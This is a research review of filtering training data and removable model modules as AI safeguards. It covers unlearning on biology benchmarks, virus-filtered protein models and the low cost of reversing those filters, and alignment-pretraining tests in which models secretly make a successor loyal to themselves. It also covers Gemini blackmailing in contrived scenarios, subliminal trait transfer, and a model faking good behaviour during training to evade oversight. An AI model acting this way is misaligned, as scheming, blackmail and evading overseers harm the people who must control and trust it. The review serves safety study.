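| Experts deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| Experts deleted, then RMU, experts put back for fine-tuning, then deleted again | 42.8 | 78.7 |

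Deleting the experts removed something specific to biology. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting them lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of other experts left it at about 79%. But in Qwen3.5 much of the biology knowledge remained, and RMU accounts for most of the fall to 32.4%. That score is lower than ignorance alone would explain, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored 40–41% on the full test.

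Fine-tuning brought the score back to 63.0%, almost the same as after deletion alone. The same happened with Intern-S2, at 64.6% and 64.3%, but not with Gemma 4. In the first two models, fine-tuning probably undid RMU and left the deletion in place.

The paper's main figure of 42.8% applies only if the developer fine-tunes the model with the extra experts in place and then deletes them. Someone who downloads the public version can fine-tune it only after the deletion, so 63.0% better indicates what they could recover. They might recover more, because the fine-tuning text was ordinary instruction data without life sciences. Retraining on virology papers would be a much harder test.

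### Using the two versions for oversight

If a subject is confined to a removable part of a model, a developer can test the same model with and without the subject. The version without it could serve as the comparison model that relearning tests and activation oracles need. Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring the marked part while the model works. If that part becomes unusually active, the model is probably using its knowledge of the subject.

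However, the difference between the versions measures what the removable part adds, and the ordinary parameters may hold the same facts. In Qwen3.5, the extra experts added 18.9 points on WMDP-Bio before RMU and 48.4 points after it. The experts had not changed, but RMU had suppressed the other copy of the knowledge in the ordinary parameters. An auditor who saw only the larger difference might wrongly conclude that nearly all the biology knowledge was in the experts. The auditor has to test the reduced version directly to find out what knowledge it retains.

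The full version can also perform poorly. With the settings that removed biology best, Shilov and colleagues' model had a biology penalty of 85% even before the removal, because so few parameters had been free to learn the subject. Looser settings reduced this penalty to 30%, but the penalty after removal then fell to 88%, below the weak filter's 95%. A biosecurity laboratory would want the looser settings, while an overseer of the public version would want the stricter ones, which limits the saving from a single training run.

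Overlapping subjects limit every version of the method. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could confine a narrower set of skills than a filter can, since the model is still trained on the surrounding biology. But Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible when a harmful subject shares most of its content with a useful one. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on the biology and health subjects in MMLU after deletion followed by RMU, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. On all other subjects, the two versions scored within about a point of each other.

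Developers also have to choose the subject and label at least some of its text before they start. Absorption makes gaps in the labels less harmful, but it can't create a module for a danger that nobody thought of. Jin and colleagues' method lets developers choose the subject later, but the removal is weaker, as seen in Qwen3.5. As with filtering, a user can still supply the missing knowledge in context.

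A filtered model contains no removed module that a thief could switch back on. If a developer uses removable modules instead, it has to guard the full version. A company that serves the model with and without a module from one set of weights also has to prevent anyone from turning on the wrong module. An open release is safer in this respect if the developer deletes the module first.

No model trained from scratch in these experiments had more than 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as training to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, calls the results preliminary. It has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

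## Biological models trained without virus data

Some developers of biological models have filtered a subject out of the training data and released the resulting weights, but no developer is known to have released a product with removable modules. The biological models learn from protein and gene sequences rather than from text about them.

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, and biologists write each as a letter. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these chains, giving a probability to each amino acid that could belong there. Biohub's *ESM3* describes a model that also learns from the shapes of proteins and from keywords for what they do. Genome models read DNA, which has four letters. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes a test in which the genome model Evo received part of a bacterial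 gene and had to write the rest.

Models trained on virus data are useful. According to Biohub, BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned a protein model on the coronavirus spike protein, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization did. The University of Glasgow reports in *Protein Language Models could transform outbreak response* that the protein model ESM-2 can identify where mutations are likely to build up in the spike protein.

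What a biological model learns from virus data could help someone design a more dangerous virus. *From prompts to genomes* notes that genome models have already produced working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Developers can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so the makers of the protein model ESM3-open and the genome model Evo 2 left certain viral data out of training.

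### What the developers measured

Nobody can ask a protein model a question in English, so researchers test its knowledge through its predictions. One common test is whether it can tell harmful mutations from harmless ones. The researchers hide one position and compute

score = log P(new amino acid) − log P(original amino acid)

Suppose a model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.40, a similar one 0.20 and a very different one 0.01. The two mutations score −0.7 and −3.7, so the model predicts that the second does more damage. Researchers then compare the model's ranking of many mutations with a ranking from laboratory measurements. The *Spearman correlation* is 1 if the rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. A model that ranks four mutations correctly except for swapping the top two has a correlation of 0.8.

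Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, removed 10.6 million sequences from the training data of ESM3-open. The removed sequences resembled viral proteins or proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The model still learned from 2.78 billion natural proteins, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. The researchers also deleted 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords so that users could not request proteins with terms related to viruses or toxins. For comparison, they trained a model on unfiltered data with the same amount of computing.

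| Test | Unfiltered | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations, other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Shapes of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The first two rows are Spearman correlations, and the third is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the predicted shape matches the real one. A correlation of 0.17 is about what a researcher with no information about the virus would get from a standard table of how often one amino acid replaces another. Hayes and colleagues conclude that ESM3-open contains essentially no information about how the tested viral families evolved.

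The filtered model predicted the shapes of viral proteins almost as well as the unfiltered one, probably because all proteins fold according to the same physics, which a model can learn from bacterial and animal proteins. The mutations a virus tolerates depend more on the particular virus, so knowledge of them is closer to Drexler's contingent knowledge.

The unfiltered model wasn't very good at viruses either. An older statistical method beat it on the viral mutations, so the filter removed a fairly modest ability.

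Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. Evo 2 does poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in those viruses, but as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well it would have done if it had been trained on their genomes.

### Five sizes of model and four filters

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, published a much larger comparison in October 2026. They trained 23 models from scratch with the design of ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The data came from a public database of about 50 million protein sequences. Each of their four filters removes everything that the narrower ones remove:

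| What the filter removes | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The researchers used three kinds of test. They measured the loss on hidden amino acids, the Spearman correlation for the effects of mutations, and how well they could predict from the model's internal workings which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. These are the changes on viral proteins when the filter removed all viruses:

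| Parameters | Rise in loss | Change in Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 in loss means that the model's typical probability for the right amino acid fell by about 16%, since e^−0.173 ≈ 0.84. The widest filter, which also removed similar proteins from other organisms, raised the largest model's loss by about 0.26, which corresponds to a 23% fall in that probability. Only the two largest models had a statistically significant drop in the mutation test. In the folding test, precision on viral proteins fell by 2.8 percentage points at 3 billion parameters.

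On other proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and the two largest models did slightly better in the folding test after filtering. Even the widest filter didn't measurably worsen the loss, although more than four fifths of what it removed wasn't viral. In contrast, when filters for language-model training data removed too much, the models usually lost some knowledge of ordinary biology. One likely reason is that a protein database records which organism each sequence comes from, whereas a text filter has to estimate a document's subject from its words.

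The effect of filtering grew with model size mainly because the unfiltered models improved more on viral mutations as they got larger. Between the smallest and the largest size, their correlation on these mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered models' rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the two kinds of model improved almost equally. As in Rathi and Radford's language models, the larger filtered models still learned more about the subject than the smaller ones, but they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size.

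These figures come from one training run per combination of model size and data, so some differences between sizes could be due to chance. The researchers also stopped at 150,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2 models. The effect of filtering was still growing at that point, so it might be larger in a fully trained model.

### What the average hides

The average rise in loss of 0.125 at 650 million parameters conceals very different results for different viruses:

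| Group of viral proteins | Number tested | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | 0.029 |
| Other viruses of eukaryotes | 1,472 | 0.027 |
| Human viruses not on biosecurity control lists | 1,461 | 0.361 |
| Listed pathogens, except influenza A | 493 | 0.070 |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 |

The third group accounts for 82% of the total rise. It consists largely of retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Retroviruses made up about 18% of the viral proteins tested but accounted for roughly 78% of the largest model's rise in loss.

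The mutation test has the same problem. Across 31 sets of laboratory measurements on viral proteins, the largest model's average correlation fell by 0.124, but the average fall was 0.342 on the six retrovirus sets and about 0.07 on the other 25. Retroviruses were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a fall. For the family that includes influenza, the change was −0.018.

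An average over a subject depends on how many examples of each part the tester included. If the five groups in the table counted equally, the rise would be 0.099 instead of 0.125. For the listed pathogens, including influenza A, it would be 0.048. An overseer who saw only the 0.125 average would overestimate the filter's effect on the viruses that matter most for biosecurity.

However, a small drop doesn't necessarily mean that the filter failed. The model may still know the subject from other data, or it may have known little about it even without the filter. The second explanation fits much of the evidence here. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses far better than any other viral family, and in the two larger sizes, filtering tended to worsen predictions most for families that the unfiltered model predicted well. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry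 of Protein Language Models*, also found that larger models improve unevenly across viral families. A useful audit would therefore report each family's score separately, next to the unfiltered model's score.

ESM-2 is also weak on viruses compared with other protein models. A better model might have more knowledge of influenza for a filter to remove, so these results don't establish how well filtering would work on such a model.

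### The price of recovery

Maiwald and colleagues then measured how much computing it would take to restore the filtered models' average performance on viral proteins by further training. At $4 an hour for an H100 chip, this cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, about $15 for the model with 650 million parameters, and less than $1 for the smallest ones. Pretraining the largest model would cost roughly $20,000 at the same rate, so reversing the filter cost less than half a percent as much.

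The estimate assumes that someone already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. It also concerns scores on prediction tests, which no benchmark yet connects to the ability to cause harm.

Between the two largest model sizes, the cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continued, a model with 100 billion parameters would cost about $2,000 to restore. This is a crude extrapolation, but it suggests that size alone won't soon make recovery too expensive for an organised group.

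In both the protein and language experiments, filtering was selective and had a larger effect on larger models. The tokens needed for recovery, however, became a larger share of the pretraining tokens as the protein models grew, whereas Rathi and Radford had found the opposite in language models. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. Larger models did learn faster from each token, but not by enough to offset the wider gap they had to close.

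The two studies may disagree partly because Maiwald and colleagues pretrained models of every size on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford pretrained larger models on more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model needs 100 million tokens to recover and one ten times larger needs 150 million. If both were pretrained on 100 billion tokens, recovery takes 0.10% as many tokens as pretraining for the small model and 0.15% for the larger one. If the larger model was instead pretrained on ten times as many tokens, its share falls to 0.015%, even though it still needs 150 million tokens to recover. The total number of tokens matters more than the share to someone paying for the computing.

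### What "tamper-resistant" means

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100, although O'Brien and colleagues describe that paper's filtered language models as tamper-resistant. The estimate is based on the original experiments, in which four training runs took about 17 hours on two chips, or 8.5 chip-hours each. Maiwald and colleagues round this up to nearly 10 chip-hours, which costs about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

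"Reversing" may be slightly too strong, since O'Brien and colleagues reported that the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one at the end of their longest run. But the price is hard to reconcile with a statement by Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025). He said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training.

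Both descriptions of the safeguard can be accurate because they use different standards. A filter can last many times longer than earlier safeguards and still take few resources to undo, because the earlier ones took almost none. Maiwald and colleagues say that a tamper-resistant safeguard must take substantial resources to remove, and neither filter meets that standard if only computing is counted.

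The rest of the cost is for data and expertise. For O'Brien and colleagues' language models, suitable text could cost hundreds of times as much as the computing, so most of the protection comes from the difficulty of getting that text. Protein models have much less of this protection because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

Expertise is probably a weak barrier too. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 253 of 1,196 models were fine-tuned versions of existing ones, most often ESM-2, so many biologists already know how to retrain such a model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from open biological models. GovAI expects data filtering to slow or deter misuse but not block it.

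A laboratory that needs a filtered model for vaccine research can also restore the missing knowledge for the same small sum, so excluding virus data hinders legitimate users less than it first appears.

Developers can also control access to the model itself. Biohub (2026) released a newer set of protein models in May. Biohub's *ESMC-6B-hf* page describes guardrails on its own platform that restrict requests involving controlled pathogens and toxins. Those guardrails don't apply to copies of the weights that people download and run themselves.

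Maiwald and colleagues see more promise in controlling data. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model got worse at those families and changed little on the rest. Training on related viruses was not enough for it to learn a family well. Restricting access to newly collected sequences from a dangerous family could therefore limit what future models learn about it, but would have little effect for families whose sequences are already in public databases.

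## Whether starting knowledge changes how a model behaves

Filtering experiments mostly measure what a model knows. Drexler predicted that what a system starts with also affects what it does, and Bieger and colleagues made a similar prediction. Training text could affect behavior through knowledge, since a model that lacks a fact can't use it in a plan. It could also affect behavior through disposition, since text that describes how AI systems act may lead a model to act the same way.

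### Leaving out text about AI

One proposal would keep models ignorant of their own situation by leaving text on machine learning and the supervision of AI systems out of their training data. A model with harmful goals might behave well during training so that it can pursue them after release. To do this, it has to know that it is in training, roughly how training changes it, what its overseers reward, and how a test differs from real use. If the overseers read its internal states, it also has to know that such methods exist. A model could hardly work all of this out from unrelated material, but ordinary web text explains it. The crudest version of the proposal drops whole research forums and a large archive of machine learning papers.

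The main drawback is that the model becomes a worse assistant for safety research. Under the proposal, developers would accept this drawback, check the ignorant model first, and then fine-tune it on the research it needs while monitoring it closely. They would withhold the exact test procedures from every model, including the fine-tuned one. Removing the machine learning papers might also weaken general reasoning, although they make up a tiny part of the training text.

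This is Drexler's argument applied to one subject, and it has the same weakness, because a model can learn what it is and who is watching it from the files and web pages it reads while doing a task. The proposal is therefore most useful if the harmful goals would otherwise form during training, before the model can use a search engine.

### Good examples and bad examples

The closest experiment also removed text about AI, but it measured which actions a model chooses, not how well it could deceive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of terms to filter out documents about AI and menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, so it probably caught a good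 deal of other material. The last two were trained on the ordinary text plus made-up documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The made-up documents covered the scenarios in the article questions, with about 2,800 documents per question, and none of the textbook questions. These are the shares of harmful choices after pretraining:

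| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than filtering. This effect also carried over to scenarios the documents hadn't covered, whereas the small effect of the bad examples did not.

The 45% is less alarming than it looks. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the two actions in both orders, so a model that ignored the content and always picked the first action would score exactly 50%. The ordinary model may therefore have had no strong tendency either way. If so, the bad examples removed a weak tendency, and only the good examples created a strong one.

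The documents changed the model's disposition by supplying content. They often showed an AI considering the harmful action and explained why it chose the alternative. The filtered model had read almost nothing about such situations, good or bad, so Tice and colleagues suspect that it also did not know the reasons against the harmful action. This counts against the proposal to remove all writing about AI, at least as a way to improve a model's choices. Tice and colleagues still see a case for removing some material, such as detailed accounts of how overseers monitor a model's written reasoning.

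All four models then went through the same later training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, a reversal that would have been hard to predict from the training text alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct a bad habit more easily if the model has a clear picture of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted.

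Timing mattered less for the good examples. After later training, models trained on them throughout pretraining made harmful choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models trained on about a tenth as many in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model without repeating pretraining.

Models trained on the good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven ability tests, and the one trained on them throughout fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions. There was only one training run for each kind of text, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful material, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Behavior was measured by having models choose between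 two written options, so a model may have learned which option a well-behaved AI would pick without becoming more likely to behave well in a long task with tools.

### Removing examples without removing the trait

It is easier to test whether people can control a model's behaviour through data in fine-tuning, because the dataset is small enough to read. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on about 25,000 examples of good answers. They picked seven habits the model seemed to acquire, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they ranked the examples by how much they seemed to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

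For most habits, removing training examples chosen to target the habit reduced it no more than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% of the data chosen to target that habit didn't make the model use such phrases less. Deleting every bold marker from the examples didn't make the model use less bold type. A model trained only on programming problems also leaned liberal and presented both sides.

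A control experiment showed that the ranking methods could work. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and training on the mixture made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. A language model asked to pick out the risky examples found 97% of them, and removing the examples it picked reduced the rate to zero. Refusal of harmful requests could also be removed, and it returned when Rosser and Lee mixed the programming problems with the examples most associated with refusal.

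The researchers think fine-tuning mostly didn't teach these habits. OLMo 3 had already seen many chatbot-style conversations late in its earlier training, and almost any fine-tuning brought out the character it had learned from them. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version that had skipped that stage. If they are right, the failures support Drexler's emphasis on the start, because the filtering came after the habits had formed. But they had expected the filtering to work, and they chose the examples while looking at the data.

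The companion report from June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, separates the effects of the questions in the fine-tuning data from those of the answers. The researchers took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. They used the same 10,000 questions each time, with answers from different models. They then looked for three traits: doubt that the year was 2026, blackmail in a contrived scenario, and distress when a user kept telling the model it was wrong.

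Doubt about the date and blackmail appeared when a newer Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the answers came from other companies' models. Distress depended more on which questions the data contained. The researchers then treated a small part of the data in different ways. For doubt about the date, this part was the 734 questions for which an answer mentioned a date:

| Answers to the 734 questions | Answers to the rest | Does the model doubt the date? |
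|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Removed | Gemini | Yes, almost as much |
| From other models | Gemini | No |
| Gemini | From other models | Yes |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 questions involving role-play, although several other small parts of the data also affected it. The researchers think Gemini blackmails largely because it tends to play along with dramatic scenes.

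Removing examples has a different effect from replacing them. After removal, the remaining data doesn't show how to respond to a date, so the model responds in whatever way fits the rest of Gemini's answers. Replacement gives it a different response to learn. A similar cause may explain why adding good examples worked better than filtering in the pretraining experiment. Filtering can remove a fact such as a virus's receptor because it appears in a limited set of documents, but thousands of unrelated answers can imply the same character.

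Another Google DeepMind report, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, traces most of Gemini's safety-related traits to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other models. If it does, the data that matter most are data that developers can inspect, which makes it more troubling that the researchers learned so little from inspecting them.

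A model can also seem well-behaved because it lacks ability. The OLMo model in the study almost never blackmailed anyone, but its reasoning also almost never mentioned that it had the opportunity. This is the kind of ignorance Drexler wanted, and it would end as soon as the model became more capable.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 a team led by Alex Cloud found a case in which even a perfect reading of the training data would not reveal what a model would learn from it. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and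 Qiu, 2026). This effect is called *subliminal learning*. Teachers that had learned to behave badly also passed that behaviour on through numbers.

One explanation is that a model can't raise the probability of "owl" without slightly shifting the probabilities of unrelated tokens. Suppose making the teacher favor owls raises its probability of writing 087 from 0.0010 to 0.0013 (invented figures). Nobody would notice the extra 087s, but the student has the same internal connections as the teacher, so learning to write 087 more often also raises its probability of saying "owl".

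Gisler and colleagues made the test harder by having the teacher model paraphrase given sentences faithfully and discarding paraphrases that changed the meaning. When the teacher had a preference for dolphins, training on its paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points if the sentences were about unrelated subjects such as software updates, and by 18 points if they called dolphins vicious bullies. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, but for those two it did not depend on what the text said.

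A content audit misses such a trait because the content shows no visible sign of it. The numbers do carry information about owls, because a model with a preference for owls produced them, but only a model built like the teacher can easily learn it. This is consistent with the rule that a system can't learn what its inputs don't reveal. Gisler and colleagues suggest checking where data came from and testing the model that produced it. Drexler's knowledge metering could include both checks, provided the record lists each text's author as well as its subject.

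How often this happens in ordinary training is less clear. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it depends on LoRA, a shortcut that trains a small adapter instead of changing all of a model's weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning can change 16.8 million numbers, while the smallest adapter, of rank 1, has 8,192. They found that the trait passed to the student with adapters of middling rank but did not pass with full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves 50% of the time when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, and 13% without them, compared with 9% for an untrained model.

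Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced part of this result to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, students with the smallest adapters picked up the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that loved cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values, which developers might use as a precaution, also strengthened the effect. More data strengthened it too, though full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than a small adapter did.

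The two student models were trained on the same numbers. An overseer who knew everything about the data could not have predicted which one would develop a preference for cats, so the overseer also needs a record of how the training was done.

Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights, and Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different models. This is one reason Google DeepMind doubts that subliminal learning explains the Gemini results, since the newer Gemini and the student had different starting weights. The student's traits also didn't match the teacher's in strength. Something in those 10,000 filtered answers still passed on blackmail and doubt about the date, and the researchers don't know what it was.

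### Models that stop at a date

Historians have built the closest thing to Drexler's controlled curriculum. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes Ranke-4B, a family of models from the University of Zurich trained only on text written before a fixed date. An ordinary chatbot's answers about what people expected in 1913 will be influenced by knowledge of the two world wars. The paper reports that the Ranke-4B models reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of a period more reliably than ordinary models do.

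Telling an ordinary model to ignore later events is a poor substitute for using a date-limited model, which is supposed not to know about them. In *ExAnte* (2025), GPT-4o drew on later knowledge in 87% of its answers to one set of questions when the prompt gave it no help with dates. *TEMPO* (Zhang, 2026) trained two models to respect a date, which cut such leaks from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Those models still knew what happened next and had only learned to leave it out.

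Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult, even when the rule is a simple cutoff date. In a discussion of *History LLMs*, a forum post by iamwil (2025), Göttlich explained that the Zurich team drops documents with doubtful dates, uses the latest date when there are several, and checks during training that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not after it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Old books often have newer introductions and footnotes, and some of these got into the training data. An early version of talkie knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the larger one knows something of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

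Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, and several others with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Their first measure is surprise, which is the model's total loss on the description of an event, converted to bits and divided by the length of the description in bytes. If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2^−120, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. For the date-limited models, surprise rose around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while for an ordinary Llama model it stayed about level. The average could still hide a few well-known later events, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events. These are the shares that each model could explain, without necessarily giving the right year:

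| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, pretraining only | 1930 | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, after chat training | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, after chat training | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, after chat training | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's lack of leaks means little because it could hardly explain anything. A fairer comparison divides the last column by the one before it, which gives 1.7% (about nine leaked events) for talkie after chat training and 3.0% (about seven) for TypewriterLM. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to journals that started before 1913 and were catalogued under their first year. One of the leaked events was the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

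These tests check for facts, but Luo and colleagues point out that later values could also have leaked and are much harder to detect. Chat training is one likely source, because it usually relies on a modern model. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and after that training a smaller version answered in lists, like a web article. To avoid such modern influence, Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in the old texts.

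Whether the answers follow the corpus depends on how one asks. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested models on 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Many questions specify a point of view. An Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, for instance, would give Thomas Macaulay much less credit for Western education in India than a British official would. The most useful comparison is between talkie and a twin with the same design that learned from the modern web. The researchers checked how often each model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the false or anachronistic ones:

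| | Talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing sentences and phrases | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing from a given point of view | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

The training text clearly affected the models' point of view as well as their factual knowledge. But when models had to write their own answers, commercial models with knowledge of later periods did better than the historical models. A capable model can imitate a period covered in its training text, so a convincing answer is no evidence that the model lacks knowledge of what came later.

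A 1930 cutoff doesn't make a model behave like a person from 1930. According to the essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, talkie sometimes names Herbert Hoover as the current president and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. Its corpus contains text from both presidencies. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes such a model as "a generative extension of what was written and preserved", a record that leaves out most of what ordinary people thought. The cutoff makes it fairly safe to predict that talkie won't know about an event in 1975, but it doesn't determine which of a century's opinions talkie will express.

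### Forecasting a model's behaviour

Drexler's claim was about prediction, and none of these studies measured it. They measured how often a model did something, which is easy to mistake for how well somebody could have predicted it. A forecaster's *Brier score* shows the difference:

score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability that the model will choose the harmful action, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an overseer knows only the rate r at which a model chooses harmful actions, the best forecast for every question is r, and the score is r(1 − r). For the article questions in the pretraining experiment, this score is 0.25 for the ordinary model, 0.21 for the filtered one and 0.08 for the one with good examples.

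In this narrow sense the last model is much easier to predict, but a model that chose the harmful action 91% of the time would be just as predictable. The overseer also has to run the test to learn r, and could do that for any model, regardless of its training data. The forecast would support Drexler only if it came from the training record, before anyone tested the model.

A few results come close to such a test. Google DeepMind mixed answers from Gemini and other models in different proportions, and doubt about the date rose smoothly with Gemini's share, so an overseer who knew the proportions could have forecast it. Blackmail varied more erratically with Gemini's share. Rosser and Lee's rankings in effect predicted which examples caused which habit, and for most habits they were no better than chance.

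Directly testing whether knowing what a model has read helps predict its behavior wouldn't require much new training. Tice and colleagues have released their four models, the training text and the questions. Researchers could write new scenarios and ask two groups of forecasters to predict what each model would do. They would give only one group a description of what each model had read, then compare the groups' Brier scores.

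## What developers disclose and what rules require

Anyone who wants to forecast a model's behaviour from its training text needs a description of that text. Tice and colleagues released theirs in full, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish very little about the text used to train their commercial models.

OpenAI made one of its more specific disclosures about gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights it released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to catch chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), mentions that OpenAI also kept only about half of several biology datasets.

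Halving a dataset is much milder than removing it. If OpenAI picked the half at random, a fact that appeared in only one document had a 50% chance of disappearing, while a fact that appeared in ten had about a 0.1% chance (1 in 2^10). The model would therefore still train on nearly everything that biologists write about often, but with fewer documents on each topic.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, who cite the gpt-oss card as an example, some developers report that they filter for safety, but none describes its method, how much data it removed or how this affected the model's abilities. Companies have reasons to withhold this information, including competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. But without the details, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI's filter worked like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed most of what the cloze test could detect, or like Anthropic's,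 which removed about a third of a small advantage. The makers of the protein model ESM3-open, by contrast, published the number of sequences they removed and a comparison with an unfiltered model.

Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and the company published the results. Its safety advisers concluded that even this version fell short of the level OpenAI calls "High" capability. On most of the tests, at least one other open model came close to the retrained version without special training.

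This helps in deciding whether to release the model, but it is little evidence of whether the filter worked. The filter may have kept the retrained model below the threshold, or a model of that size might have stayed below it anyway. Only a comparison with an unfiltered model of the same design could show which.

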